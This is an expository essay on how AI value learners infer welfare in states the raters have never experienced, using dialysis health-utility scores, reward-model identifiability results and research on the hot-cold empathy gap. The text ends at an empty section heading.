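# Limits of inferring others' welfare from extrapolated experience in AI value learning

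## Judging welfare in states one has never been in

Welfare is how well or badly a person's life, or part of it, goes for that person. Doctors, relatives and governments regularly judge other people's welfare, and AI systems that give advice now do so too. Often the judge has never had the illness, felt the pain or raised the child in question. Judges usually value such unfamiliar states by extrapolation, which means estimating their value from the values of familiar states. This matters for value learning, in which AI systems infer what people want or value from their choices, ratings or words, because the people making those choices and ratings are often extrapolating themselves.

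### Scoring life on dialysis

Health economists already ask people to judge health states they have never been in. For *Estimating the impact of pill burden on health utilities in hemodialysis therapy*, Shimoda, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 107 adults in Tokyo, none of whom was on hemodialysis, the treatment for kidney failure in which a machine filters the patient's blood. The participants read a first-person description of life on the treatment: three hospital visits a week of three to four hours each, tiredness, itchy skin, a strict diet and about 900 millilitres of water a day. Seven versions differed in the number of tablets, from 2 to 36 a day, and in how much of the water was used to swallow them.

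The scores came from time trade-off, a method in which a participant compares ten years in the described state with a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the two seem equally good to the participant. If *x* years of full health match ten years on dialysis, the state scores *x*/10. Full health scores 1, and a state that seems only as good as being dead scores 0. A variant of the method gives negative scores to states that participants think are worse than death. The mean score was 0.37 with 2 tablets a day and 0.24 with 36.

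Suppose a company trains an assistant on scores like these, and a patient with failing kidneys asks it to compare two treatments. One offers ten years on dialysis, and the other offers four years of full health followed by death. People who had never been on dialysis scored a year on it at 0.3 of a healthy year. At that score, the ten years count as three healthy ones, so the assistant recommends the second treatment. But this patient might have come to value a year on dialysis at 0.8 of a healthy year. The ten years would then have been worth eight healthy ones, twice as many as the recommended treatment offers.

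The scenario is invented, though its parts exist. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at three South Korean hospitals in which dialysis patients asked language-model chatbots about food, drugs and test results. Those chatbots supplied information. Putting a value on years of life goes further, but health systems already do it without AI. According to *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008), British decisions about paying for new drugs draw on what members of the public would give up to be rid of a condition. A patient might not notice such values inside an assistant. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes the value frameworks in clinical language models as opaque to both physicians and patients.

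### Choice, feeling and welfare

On its face, a score of 0.3 records a hypothetical choice. A reader might also take it as a forecast of how patients feel from moment to moment, or as a judgment of how well their lives go, but these three things can differ.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, from "experienced utility", the pleasure or pain of living through it. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters, so their decision utilities are equal even though their experienced utilities are very different.

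People with ordinary memories have a milder version of this problem. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The later ratings tracked the average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments, and had almost no correlation with how long the procedure took. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half the cases. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable but improved the ratings, so someone who chooses by memory can choose more pain.

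Loewenstein and Ubel point out that dialysis patients report moods close to those of healthy people, yet many would give up over half their remaining years to have working kidneys again. Dialysis therefore looks like a severe loss if judged by patients' choices, but a small one if judged by their moods. Loewenstein and Ubel think neither measure is enough by itself. Choices can rest on false predictions or be made in the heat of the moment. Mood leaves out things that people care about and have reason to care about, such as meaning and the range of activities open to them, including ones they never take up.

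In support, they cite a study of how much life people would give up for a good death. Respondents read about patients in their last month of life and could shorten a patient's life in return for less pain, more control or better support for the family during that month. Three-quarters gave up some healthy life in at least one comparison, and the median trade was more than seven months. Adding up feelings moment by moment would not easily justify giving up seven months to improve one. But the respondents were judging a state they had never been in, so their answers are open to the same doubt as the dialysis scores.

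Better brain measurements would not end the disagreement. They can be evidence about how someone decides, according to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), but settling which of that person's choices count towards their welfare requires an argument about what makes people better off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out three main philosophical theories of welfare. According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want or, in a more careful version, what they would want if fully informed. According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good even for people who neither enjoy nor want them.

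Knowing what a state feels like matters most if hedonism is true, because welfare then depends only on how the state feels. On an objective list theory, an outsider can judge much of a dialysis patient's welfare without that knowledge, by observing the patient's friendships and work. Desire theories are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age and may now stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the lives outside, so he stays. If only his present desires count, he has chosen well, yet life outside might have been better for him. The standard response is to ask what he would want if he knew all the facts. If those facts include what it is like to live as a gardener, the desire theorist needs the same kind of knowledge as the hedonist.

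### What a value learner has to work with

In value learning, developers use people's choices or ratings to train a reward model, a function that gives each outcome a score representing its value to people. They then train an assistant to aim for high scores. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses "value learning" more narrowly, to mean automatically inferring an individual's value system. In the dialysis case, the reward model would be trained on descriptions paired with scores, and would then also score descriptions that nobody had rated, such as dialysis at home overnight.

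This procedure does not guarantee that its output is welfare. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. They argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that a total of elicited preferences may fail to track welfare. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize training language models on human rankings, because the method works the same way whatever the rankers value, and what they prefer need not match a fuller idea of flourishing.

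Unfamiliar states add a further difficulty because people can judge them only by the rewards they anticipate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models a person's choice between two courses of events as a response to both the rewards each has already brought and the rewards the person anticipates from where it ends. Dialysis had brought the Tokyo participants no rewards, good or bad, so their scores reflected only anticipation.

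An overseer, meaning a human whose ratings or decisions train or supervise an AI system, can draw on their own experience to judge a state they have never been in. Someone who has never had dialysis has still been thirsty, itchy, worn out and stuck in a waiting room, and can work from those memories, well or badly. An AI system has mostly text, ratings and choices that record other people's thirst and tiredness, and has none of its own to compare them with. Those records can cover far more lives than one overseer's memory does. Hwang and colleagues tested their language models on questions from a South Korean kidney-disease forum with over 15,000 members, and a developer can train a model on many such forums at once.

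### Three routes to a judgement

The most natural way to judge a state one has never been in is to imagine being in it. The Tokyo participants did this using a page of description. Such a description mostly lists what illness adds and takes away, and it is easy to picture the first week and forget the third year. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, found that healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to be in a bad mood on average, whereas patients reported a good mood on average. As far as anyone has shown, an AI system has no past thirst or tiredness to imagine from, but it relies on imagination indirectly whenever its training data come from people who imagined the state they were judging.

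Alternatively, the judge can rely on people who are or have been in the state. The classic version of this idea is John Stuart Mill's proposal that those who have tried two kinds of pleasure are the "competent judges" of which is better. Dialysis patients who remember being well come as close to this as anyone can, but their testimony still needs interpreting. In the same interview, they may report a good mood and a readiness to give up half their remaining life. When they speak from memory, they may neglect duration, as the colonoscopy patients did. Researchers also decide how much of the judging to leave to patients. Shimoda and colleagues had ten dialysis patients test and comment on the descriptions in a pilot, but took the main survey's scores only from the general public.

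The remaining approach is to reason from values already known. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes it as an answer to the value generalization problem, which is how to predict a person's values over outcomes about which they have never shown a preference. Statistics can sometimes solve this, as when a music service uses data from millions of other listeners to predict that someone will like an unknown band. An outcome without precedent has no such data. Yet de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a complete stranger, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because scorpions threaten health and nearly everyone values health.

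Overseers and AI systems can both reason like this, and for dialysis it partly works. Someone who has never been on dialysis can work out that a woman who lives for long trips abroad will mind a treatment that ties her to a hospital three days a week. But in de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of an outcome consists of what it is worth in itself and the difference it makes to other things the person values. The inference about the trips covers only the second. To judge how bad it is to be thirsty every day for years, apart from anything the thirst prevents, an overseer or AI system must rely on imagination or on someone who has been that thirsty.

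### Uncertain, biased and impossible estimates

An estimate is uncertain when the errors in it scatter. The Tokyo scores scattered a great deal, from −1 to 0.95 across the seven versions. For the version with 2 tablets the standard deviation was 0.58, which with 107 people gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 0.26 to 0.48. More raters would help. The interval shrinks with the square root of their number, so 10,000 similar people would bring it down to about 0.01 either side of the mean. (Some of the scatter is no error at all, since people really do differ in how much they would mind.)

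When raters' errors lean the same way, adding more raters does not reduce the bias. If all 10,000 overlook adaptation, the process by which feelings, skills and aims adjust to a lasting change, their average will be precise but wrong, and the narrow interval around it will not reveal the error. The estimate has to be checked against outside evidence, such as reports from people who have lived in the state, and then corrected. Whether it is biased, however, depends on what it is meant to measure. A score of 0.3 for dialysis looks far too low as a forecast of mood, but it may be roughly right as a record of what many patients would choose, because anyone who would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys is scoring dialysis below 0.5.

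An estimate is impossible in principle when no amount of the available evidence would determine the value. There may be no value to find. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) reports the worry that very poor health states are so hard to judge that people may have no well-defined utilities for them. Or a value may exist, but the evidence may fit several answers equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone, even with a preference for simpler explanations, cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. Or the judge may lack knowledge that only the experience teaches, as the philosophical argument from transformative experience claims. If that argument is correct, the limit depends on who is judging, and a former patient may know what a healthy overseer cannot.

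Psychological research on failures to predict feelings supports the claim that people's judgments of welfare in unfamiliar states are biased. This is in tension with the claim that such welfare cannot be judged at all, because a researcher can show that healthy people underestimate well-being on dialysis only by comparing their estimates with a more accurate one.

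## How value learners extend known preferences to new outcomes

A value learner infers the rewards that would explain people's choices, then applies those rewards to outcomes nobody has chosen between. Both steps need assumptions, and for an unfamiliar state, the estimate can depend more on these assumptions than on the choices.

### From choices to rewards

If people always took the best option open to them, one choice would prove that the chosen option had the highest reward. People make mistakes, so researchers usually assume "noisy rationality" instead: the better an option is, the more likely a person is to pick it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of picking option *c* as

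P(*c*) = exp(β·*r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β·*r*(*c′*))

Here *r*(*c*) is the reward of option *c*, and the sum runs over every option *c′* the person could have picked. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that choice is completely random when β is zero and approaches perfect optimization as β grows. When two options have rewards of 2 and 0, a person with a β of 1 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a person with a β of 0.1 picks it 55% of the time.

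The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies that by the probability of the observed choice under that function, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose a patient either minds taking tablets, so that the treatment with fewer tablets is worth 2 more, or does not mind at all. The learner initially assigns each possibility a probability of 50%. If the patient picks the treatment with fewer tablets, the probability that they mind rises to 64%. After three such choices, it is 85%.

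The calculation depends on knowing what the options were. Jeon and colleagues apply it to a person who switches off a robot when they could have done nothing. The learner infers that stopping the robot was better than whatever it was about to do. But they warn that a learner can get such unstated options wrong. A patient who attends dialysis three times a week is choosing it over death, but a learner that assumed the alternative was a free afternoon would infer that the patient enjoys dialysis.

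### Training on comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs, because people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a consistent score. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which is noisy-rational choice between two options with β set to 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the probability that a person prefers *y* to *y′* as

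P(*y* over *y′*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))))

If two items have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. An item that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. In training, a neural network scores each item, and the developer's software adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as it can. If a rater misjudges a state they have never been in, the software fits the network to that preference in the same way as to any other.

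Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The scores therefore have no fixed zero, unlike those from the time trade-off, which sets zero at being dead. A reward model trained only on comparisons between dialysis regimens could rank them perfectly without showing whether any of them was better than death.

Extra labels can supply the missing reference points. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models that give each response a spread as well as an average score. Pairwise preferences cannot determine either, because every predicted preference stays the same if all the averages shift by the same amount, or if the averages and spreads are multiplied by the same positive number. The paper proves that two further labels, each recording whether a response clears a set threshold, are enough to determine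 both. Death and full health provide similar reference points in the time trade-off.

### A feature that never varied

Suppose the reward of a condition is a weighted sum of two features:

*r* = *a* × (hours of exhaustion a day) + *b* × (hours of severe thirst a day)

Everyone in the training data compared conditions that cause exhaustion but no severe thirst. Suppose two reward models both set *a* to −1, but Model A sets *b* to 0 and Model B sets *b* to −2.

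| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour of exhaustion | −1 | −1 |
| 4 hours of exhaustion | −4 | −4 |
| 2 hours of exhaustion and 3 of thirst | −2 | −8 |

The models make the same prediction for every comparison in the data. For example, both predict that 95% of people would choose one hour of exhaustion over four. No number of additional comparisons of the same kind would distinguish the models, because *b* is always multiplied by zero. But their predictions differ when the choice is between the condition with thirst and four hours of exhaustion. Model A predicts that 88% of people would choose the condition with thirst, and Model B predicts that 2% would.

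A Bayesian learner whose starting probabilities treat the two weights as independent would finish with the same probabilities for *b* that it started with. Many training methods penalize large weights, which would push *b* to zero. The developer would then have a model that scores severe thirst as harmless, although no rater expressed that view, and could not tell from the score where the view came from.

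This also happens when thirst is present but the same in both options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a room. A person compares two paths to the goal, one over a rug and one around it. The robot learns that the person wants it to keep off the rug, but nothing about how much reaching the goal matters. The Tokyo survey could have had the same problem. All seven of its descriptions included three hospital visits a week, so comparing them only with each other would have revealed nothing about the visits. The survey compared each description with full health, which did capture the visits, but only combined with everything else in the description.

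Real reward models have thousands of features, which the training data can cover more or less well. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage with a quantity they call connectivity, which is high when the training comparisons vary in the ways that matter for the test cases. For a weighted sum, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, or roughly the amount of variation in the direction the data cover worst. Their upper limit on the model's error has connectivity in the denominator, so it guarantees nothing in the thirst example, where connectivity is zero.

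They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 preference pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general requests to a chatbot. The models trained on the two datasets that emphasize safety ranked 74% and 75% of test pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the model whose training data came from the same source as the test. Besides coverage, the size of the differences between learned scores affected accuracy. These differences were smaller for the dataset with the highest connectivity, which reached only 78% as a result. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with that model, and only indirectly with people.

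Poor coverage can also lead directly to bad choices. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case with four options, where two of them are compared only once in the data. Depending on the result of that comparison, the reward function that best fits the data can favour an inferior option over the best one.

### What unlimited data would leave open

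Some gaps would remain even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain compatible with infinite data of various kinds. For example, watching people act does not constrain the reward of events that cannot be reached in the setting where they act.

Behaviour also doesn't reveal when a reward arrives. Suppose someone gains 5 points for entering a room and loses 5 for leaving. If the points are adjusted for discounting the future, the visit is worth the same as before, so the person's behaviour doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a theorem that, however rich the data, expert behaviour identifies rewards only up to changes of this kind. A learner could therefore know which treatments patients choose without knowing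 whether the hours on the machine or the hours afterwards are the bad part, which matters if welfare consists of how each moment feels.

Skalse and colleagues point out that such ambiguity is often harmless, because it does not matter which compatible reward function the learner picks if they all recommend the same action. This holds only while the setting stays the same. The researchers say that no guarantee is possible if the learner moves to a setting with very different reachable states, where the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning method's "inductive bias", meaning its built-in tendencies. A learner is close to this situation when it learns from a healthy person's choices and must then judge outcomes for that person on dialysis.

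Training an assistant against a reward model makes it more likely that known preferences will be extended to new outcomes. The assistant produces whatever scores well, including responses that were rare in the comparison data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reward model must then extrapolate. It adds that a reward model can predict most held-out preferences correctly and still fail systematically for a minority of raters. People with a rare illness could easily be such a minority.

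### What fills the gap in practice

For language models, much of the inductive bias comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text before any training on preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

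To check whether the preference data caused the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again, and with about 77,000 preference pairs it narrowed early in training but did not close. Around 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to reduce it substantially. A pair of reward models from other developers, trained by a method that keeps more of the original language model intact, still differed after more than 630,000. Scoring one-word answers is very different from judging illness, but these models had much more data about love and freedom than most reward models have about life on dialysis, and pretraining still influenced their scores.

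Developers can also deliberately influence how a model extends known preferences to new outcomes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. The preferences were consistent with both values, but each copy generalised according to the documents it had trained on. The first favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

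This technique may not be reliable in general. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a related experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. The effects tended to disappear after the model was later trained in reasoning, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests. The cheese experiment still shows that identical preferences can lead to different values, but not that developers know how to choose the right values for a state their raters have never been in.

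### Separating values from errors

A developer could fix the thirst problem by finding people who have been severely thirsty and recording their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that more observation cannot fix. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the actions. They ask whether an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could infer the reward function.

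A person's behaviour alone does not determine what they value, because any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Suppose a woman always picks tea over coffee. At least three explanations predict every choice she will make: she values tea more and is good at getting what she values, she values coffee more and is perfectly bad at getting it, or she wants nothing and picks tea by reflex.

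Choosing the simplest account of a person's behavior, as scientists do when several theories fit their data, cannot distinguish the person's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A programmer can turn the sensible account of the tea drinker into the perverse one by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length.

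Simplicity may even favour the empty accounts. A program that reproduces someone's behaviour needs very little extra code to add that the person wants nothing and simply behaves that way. A sensible account has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

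The argument about minus signs is the more secure of these two results, because it assumes only a programming language in which simple operations have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than empty ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments, such as the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. But the argument about minus signs is enough to show that simplicity alone does not determine which account is right.

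Looking inside the person's head might help, but only with further assumptions. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but would still have to assume that a variable labelled "cards" really represented the cards.

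Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. They argue that people must already share many of these assumptions, since people constantly attribute wants and mistakes to one another and often agree. One such assumption, noisy rationality, is that people make random mistakes and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. If people are biased in the same direction each time, a learner that assumes noisy rationality treats the bias as something they value.

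This is the difficulty with the dialysis scores. A healthy man says he would give up seven of ten years to avoid dialysis. He may foresee life on dialysis accurately and dislike it that much. Or he may dislike it far less than he thinks and be wrong about what it would be like. Both accounts predict his answer, and the noisy-rational formula credits him with the strong dislike because it has no place for a systematic misprediction. To decide between them, a researcher needs an assumption such as "people usually report their present mood accurately". The patients' reports of good moods then count against his forecast. Someone who rejected that assumption could reply that the patients are the ones who are mistaken. (Keeping several candidate reward functions in play would at least avoid false confidence.)

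### Inferring values from other values

According to de Font-Reaulx, most value-learning research makes the value generalization problem look harder than it is by treating values as a long, unstructured list. He thinks values are structured because people want many things for the sake of other things. His confident guess about Macron's cousin and the scorpion relies on that structure.

His formula for the value *V* of an outcome *o* is

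*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

The term *r*(*o*) is the outcome's intrinsic value, what it is worth in itself. The sum covers every other outcome *x* that *o* makes more or less likely. For each one, Impact is the expected value with *o* minus the expected value without it:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = (*V*(*x*)·P(*x* given *o*) + *V*(not *x*)·P(not *x* given *o*)) − (*V*(*x*)·P(*x* given not *o*) + *V*(not *x*)·P(not *x* given not *o*))

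De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and the vaccine lowers her chance of catching it from 40% to 10%. Her expected value is −1 with the vaccine and −4 without it, so the vaccine's impact is 3. If she were already immune, its impact would be zero.

An ordinary value learner that sees Miriam choose the flu vaccine may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then have no reason to expect her to avoid people with the flu, or to skip the vaccine if she turned out to be immune. De Font-Reaulx blames the use of utility functions, which record how much a person values each outcome but not why. A learner that represents her reasons can infer from the vaccination that she wants to avoid the flu, and use that to predict her preferences about things she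 has never faced. He thinks the same reasoning extends to unprecedented disasters, since people would hate them for destroying things whose value is already known.

The method works well when an outcome matters mainly for its consequences. A scorpion in the bedroom, for example, matters almost entirely because it might sting someone. The learner often needs to know only whether the outcome is good or bad. It can predict that a stranger would want to avoid a scorpion sting without knowing exactly how one feels.

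The formula helps much less when an outcome matters because of what it is like to experience. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which David Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. Explanations by consequences end in outcomes that people care about for their own sake, and the formula takes those intrinsic values as given. It offers no way to work out *r*(*o*) for a pain the person has never felt.

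Suppose a learner correctly works out that the trips and working hours someone would lose to dialysis are worth −3 to them. If the daily thirst and tiredness are worth −1 in themselves, the total is −4, and dialysis is better than an alternative treatment worth −8. If they are worth −12, the total is −15, and the alternative is better. The method does not supply this value, which is the thirst weight from the earlier example, and knowing more about the person's plans and projects would not determine it.

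Even the part about consequences needs care, because the probabilities in the formula are the person's own. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of someone who smokes because they falsely believe it has little effect on their health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help them to smoke. People can easily form such false beliefs about unfamiliar states. If a healthy woman thinks that nobody on dialysis can hold a job, the formula will count the loss of her career as part of the value of dialysis, whether or not she would lose it. The result would describe her present values correctly but could be wrong about her future welfare.

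### Applying one's own reward model to others

If the missing quantity is what a state is worth in itself, an agent with its own rewards might use those to estimate it. Beren Millidge's essay on brains and AI systems, *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), suggests how this could happen. His reward model predicts the agent's own rewards, whereas the ones discussed so far predict other people's preferences. He reasons that an agent cannot experience every possible state, so it has to learn to predict how rewarding a new one would be. It does this from an internal representation of the world in which similar situations lie close together. "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" have much in common, so a reward model that has learned to value one highly may give some of that value to the other.

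Millidge calls this "proto-empathy" and thinks it could arise even in an agent whose rewards are purely selfish. If so, designers might not have to build concern for others from nothing. It would also suggest that an agent could extrapolate by representing the other person's state and using its own reward model to make a prediction.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that a preference for one's own experiences would not lastingly extend to other people's similar experiences. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking tofu does not make people keep liking feta once they have tasted it. Byrnes considers "I eat tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eats tofu" at least as different, since only the first fills his own stomach. If his reward model predicted a reward from Ahmed's meal, the reward would not arrive, and the error would train the model to distinguish the two cases.

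Byrnes accepts part of Millidge's account. He agrees that a baby who likes hugs might briefly feel good about someone else's hug, until learning corrects the mistake. He also agrees that the overlap in ideas lasts, because thinking about Ahmed's tofu and about one's own draws on the same concept of tofu. He accepts that people routinely simulate what others feel, but he denies that this makes them care. He thinks evolution must have added some specific mechanism for lasting concern, which either protects the baby's kind of good feeling from correction or makes use of the overlap.

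One reader suggested that no extra mechanism would be needed in a very social species, where a young animal eats only if others are doing well. Others' well-being would then predict the animal's own rewards, and learning would preserve the link. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood lessons once their situation changes. He grew up knowing he was forbidden to drive, but started driving without hesitation when he was old enough. His case rests on everyday examples like this one, not experiments, but the central point about error signals follows from how reward prediction works. An agent that keeps learning from its own rewards will correct its prediction errors until it no longer expects a reward when other people eat.

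An agent can care about others and still misjudge their welfare, and spillover would be a poor guide to welfare even if it lasted. An agent that liked tofu would place a high value on Ahmed eating tofu even if Ahmed hated it. In a reply to another reader, Byrnes explains when an analogy between two experiences is sound. Someone who enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu has good reason to expect the same pleasure from feta, because the source of the pleasure is present in both, but someone who likes tofu for its taste does not. By that standard, a person who has been exhausted by the flu can say something about exhaustion on dialysis, to the extent that the two feel alike. They cannot use the comparison to put a value on years of thirst if they have never been thirsty for more than an afternoon.

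The correction Byrnes describes would not improve the estimate either. When the agent learns that Ahmed's lunch brings it no reward, its prediction moves towards zero, the lunch's value to the agent. The prediction would move towards the lunch's value to Ahmed only if the training signal came from Ahmed.

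## The hot-cold empathy gap

A person judging how bad years of thirst would be in themselves has to imagine being thirsty, and their answer may depend on whether they have just had a drink. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) groups hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, moods, emotions and drug cravings together as "visceral factors". These feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and change how much a person wants other things. Loewenstein proposed that people give a visceral factor too much weight while they feel it, and too little when it is in the future, in the past or felt by someone else.

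Psychologists call a person "hot" while they are in a state like this and "cold" otherwise. The words don't refer to temperature, and several of the experiments make people "hot" by chilling them. The hot-cold empathy gap is the tendency of people who are cold to misjudge the force of a hot state. The name also covers the reverse error, in which people who are hot misjudge what they or others want when cold. People can make either error about their future selves, their past selves or someone else, as these everyday examples show.

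| Person judged | A cold judge misjudges a hot state | A hot judge misjudges a cold state |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself later | After a big meal, someone expects to resist cake tomorrow | A hungry diner orders more than they will want by the end of the meal |
| Oneself earlier | A sober person cannot understand last month's relapse | A parched walker cannot understand leaving the water at home |
| Someone else | A rested reader underestimates a lost hiker's thirst | A thirsty walker assumes that everyone else is thirsty |

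The most important case for AI oversight is a comfortable person judging somebody else's pain, thirst or fear, because overseers usually work in comfort. The same empathy gap may lead medical staff to undertreat pain.

Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, offer an explanation for why imagination does not close the gap. Emotions and drives change what people pay attention to, how close events seem, how they interpret what they see and what they feel inclined to do, and people have little insight into these effects. A comfortable person can picture a dry mouth fairly well but has much more trouble picturing being unable to think about anything except water. Loewenstein cites a description of cocaine addicts who, during a binge, stop caring about food, sleep, money and even the people they love.

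### A formula for the error

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this kind of error into a formula. They argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far the change will go. Write *u*(*c*, *s*) for the utility of an experience *c* to someone in state *s*. A person who is now in state *s′* and tries to predict that utility arrives at

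predicted *u*(*c*, *s*) = (1 − α)·*u*(*c*, *s*) + α·*u*(*c*, *s′*)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 the person assumes their present tastes will not change.

Suppose a pain is worth −10 to someone suffering it. To someone comfortable, going by their present tastes, the same pain looks like −2. If α is 0.5, the comfortable person predicts

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−2) = −6

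They realise that the pain will be worse than it now seems, but they make only half of the adjustment they need to make.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had office workers choose a snack to receive a week later. The workers chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of those two times. Loewenstein and his co-authors report the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a Mars bar.

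| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Workers took their future hunger into account, since those choosing for a hungry afternoon picked more unhealthy snacks. But their present hunger also affected the choice, although it would be gone by the time the snack arrived. If 78% and 26% show what people really want when hungry and when full, as Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, then the full workers' choices shifted by 30 of the 52 percentage points they should have, which corresponds to an α of about 0.4. The hungry workers did a little better, with an α of about 0.3. These figures are rough because percentages of people are not utilities. The workers made this mistake even though they had all been hungry thousands of times.

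The formula is about a person's own future tastes, but one experiment in the same article gives some support for extending it to another person, with *u*(*c*, *s*) standing for that person's utility. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to some participants and asked them for a selling price, which averaged $6.37. Participants without mugs would pay $1.85 on average, which fits people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. Each group then guessed the other's price and earned a reward for accuracy. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39. Both guesses were a little over halfway from the guessers' own price to the correct one, which gives an α of about 0.45 in each case. The price of a mug is very different from the badness of a pain, but the result suggests that a value like 0.5 is not unreasonable.

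Loewenstein and colleagues call their formula too restrictive to serve as a general definition. It uses the same α for every kind of state, so a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would have to be equally bad at predicting both. Under the formula, people can underestimate or overestimate suffering, depending on how the judge's present tastes differ from those of the person in the state. A comfortable judge underestimates a sharp pain. People adapt to many lasting conditions, and a judge who has not adapted tends to overestimate the harm. Chronic pain may be an exception. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) lists it, along with mental illness, among the problems people are most likely to undervalue, on the grounds that it is hard to imagine and people adapt to it poorly.

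### Deciding what counts as torture

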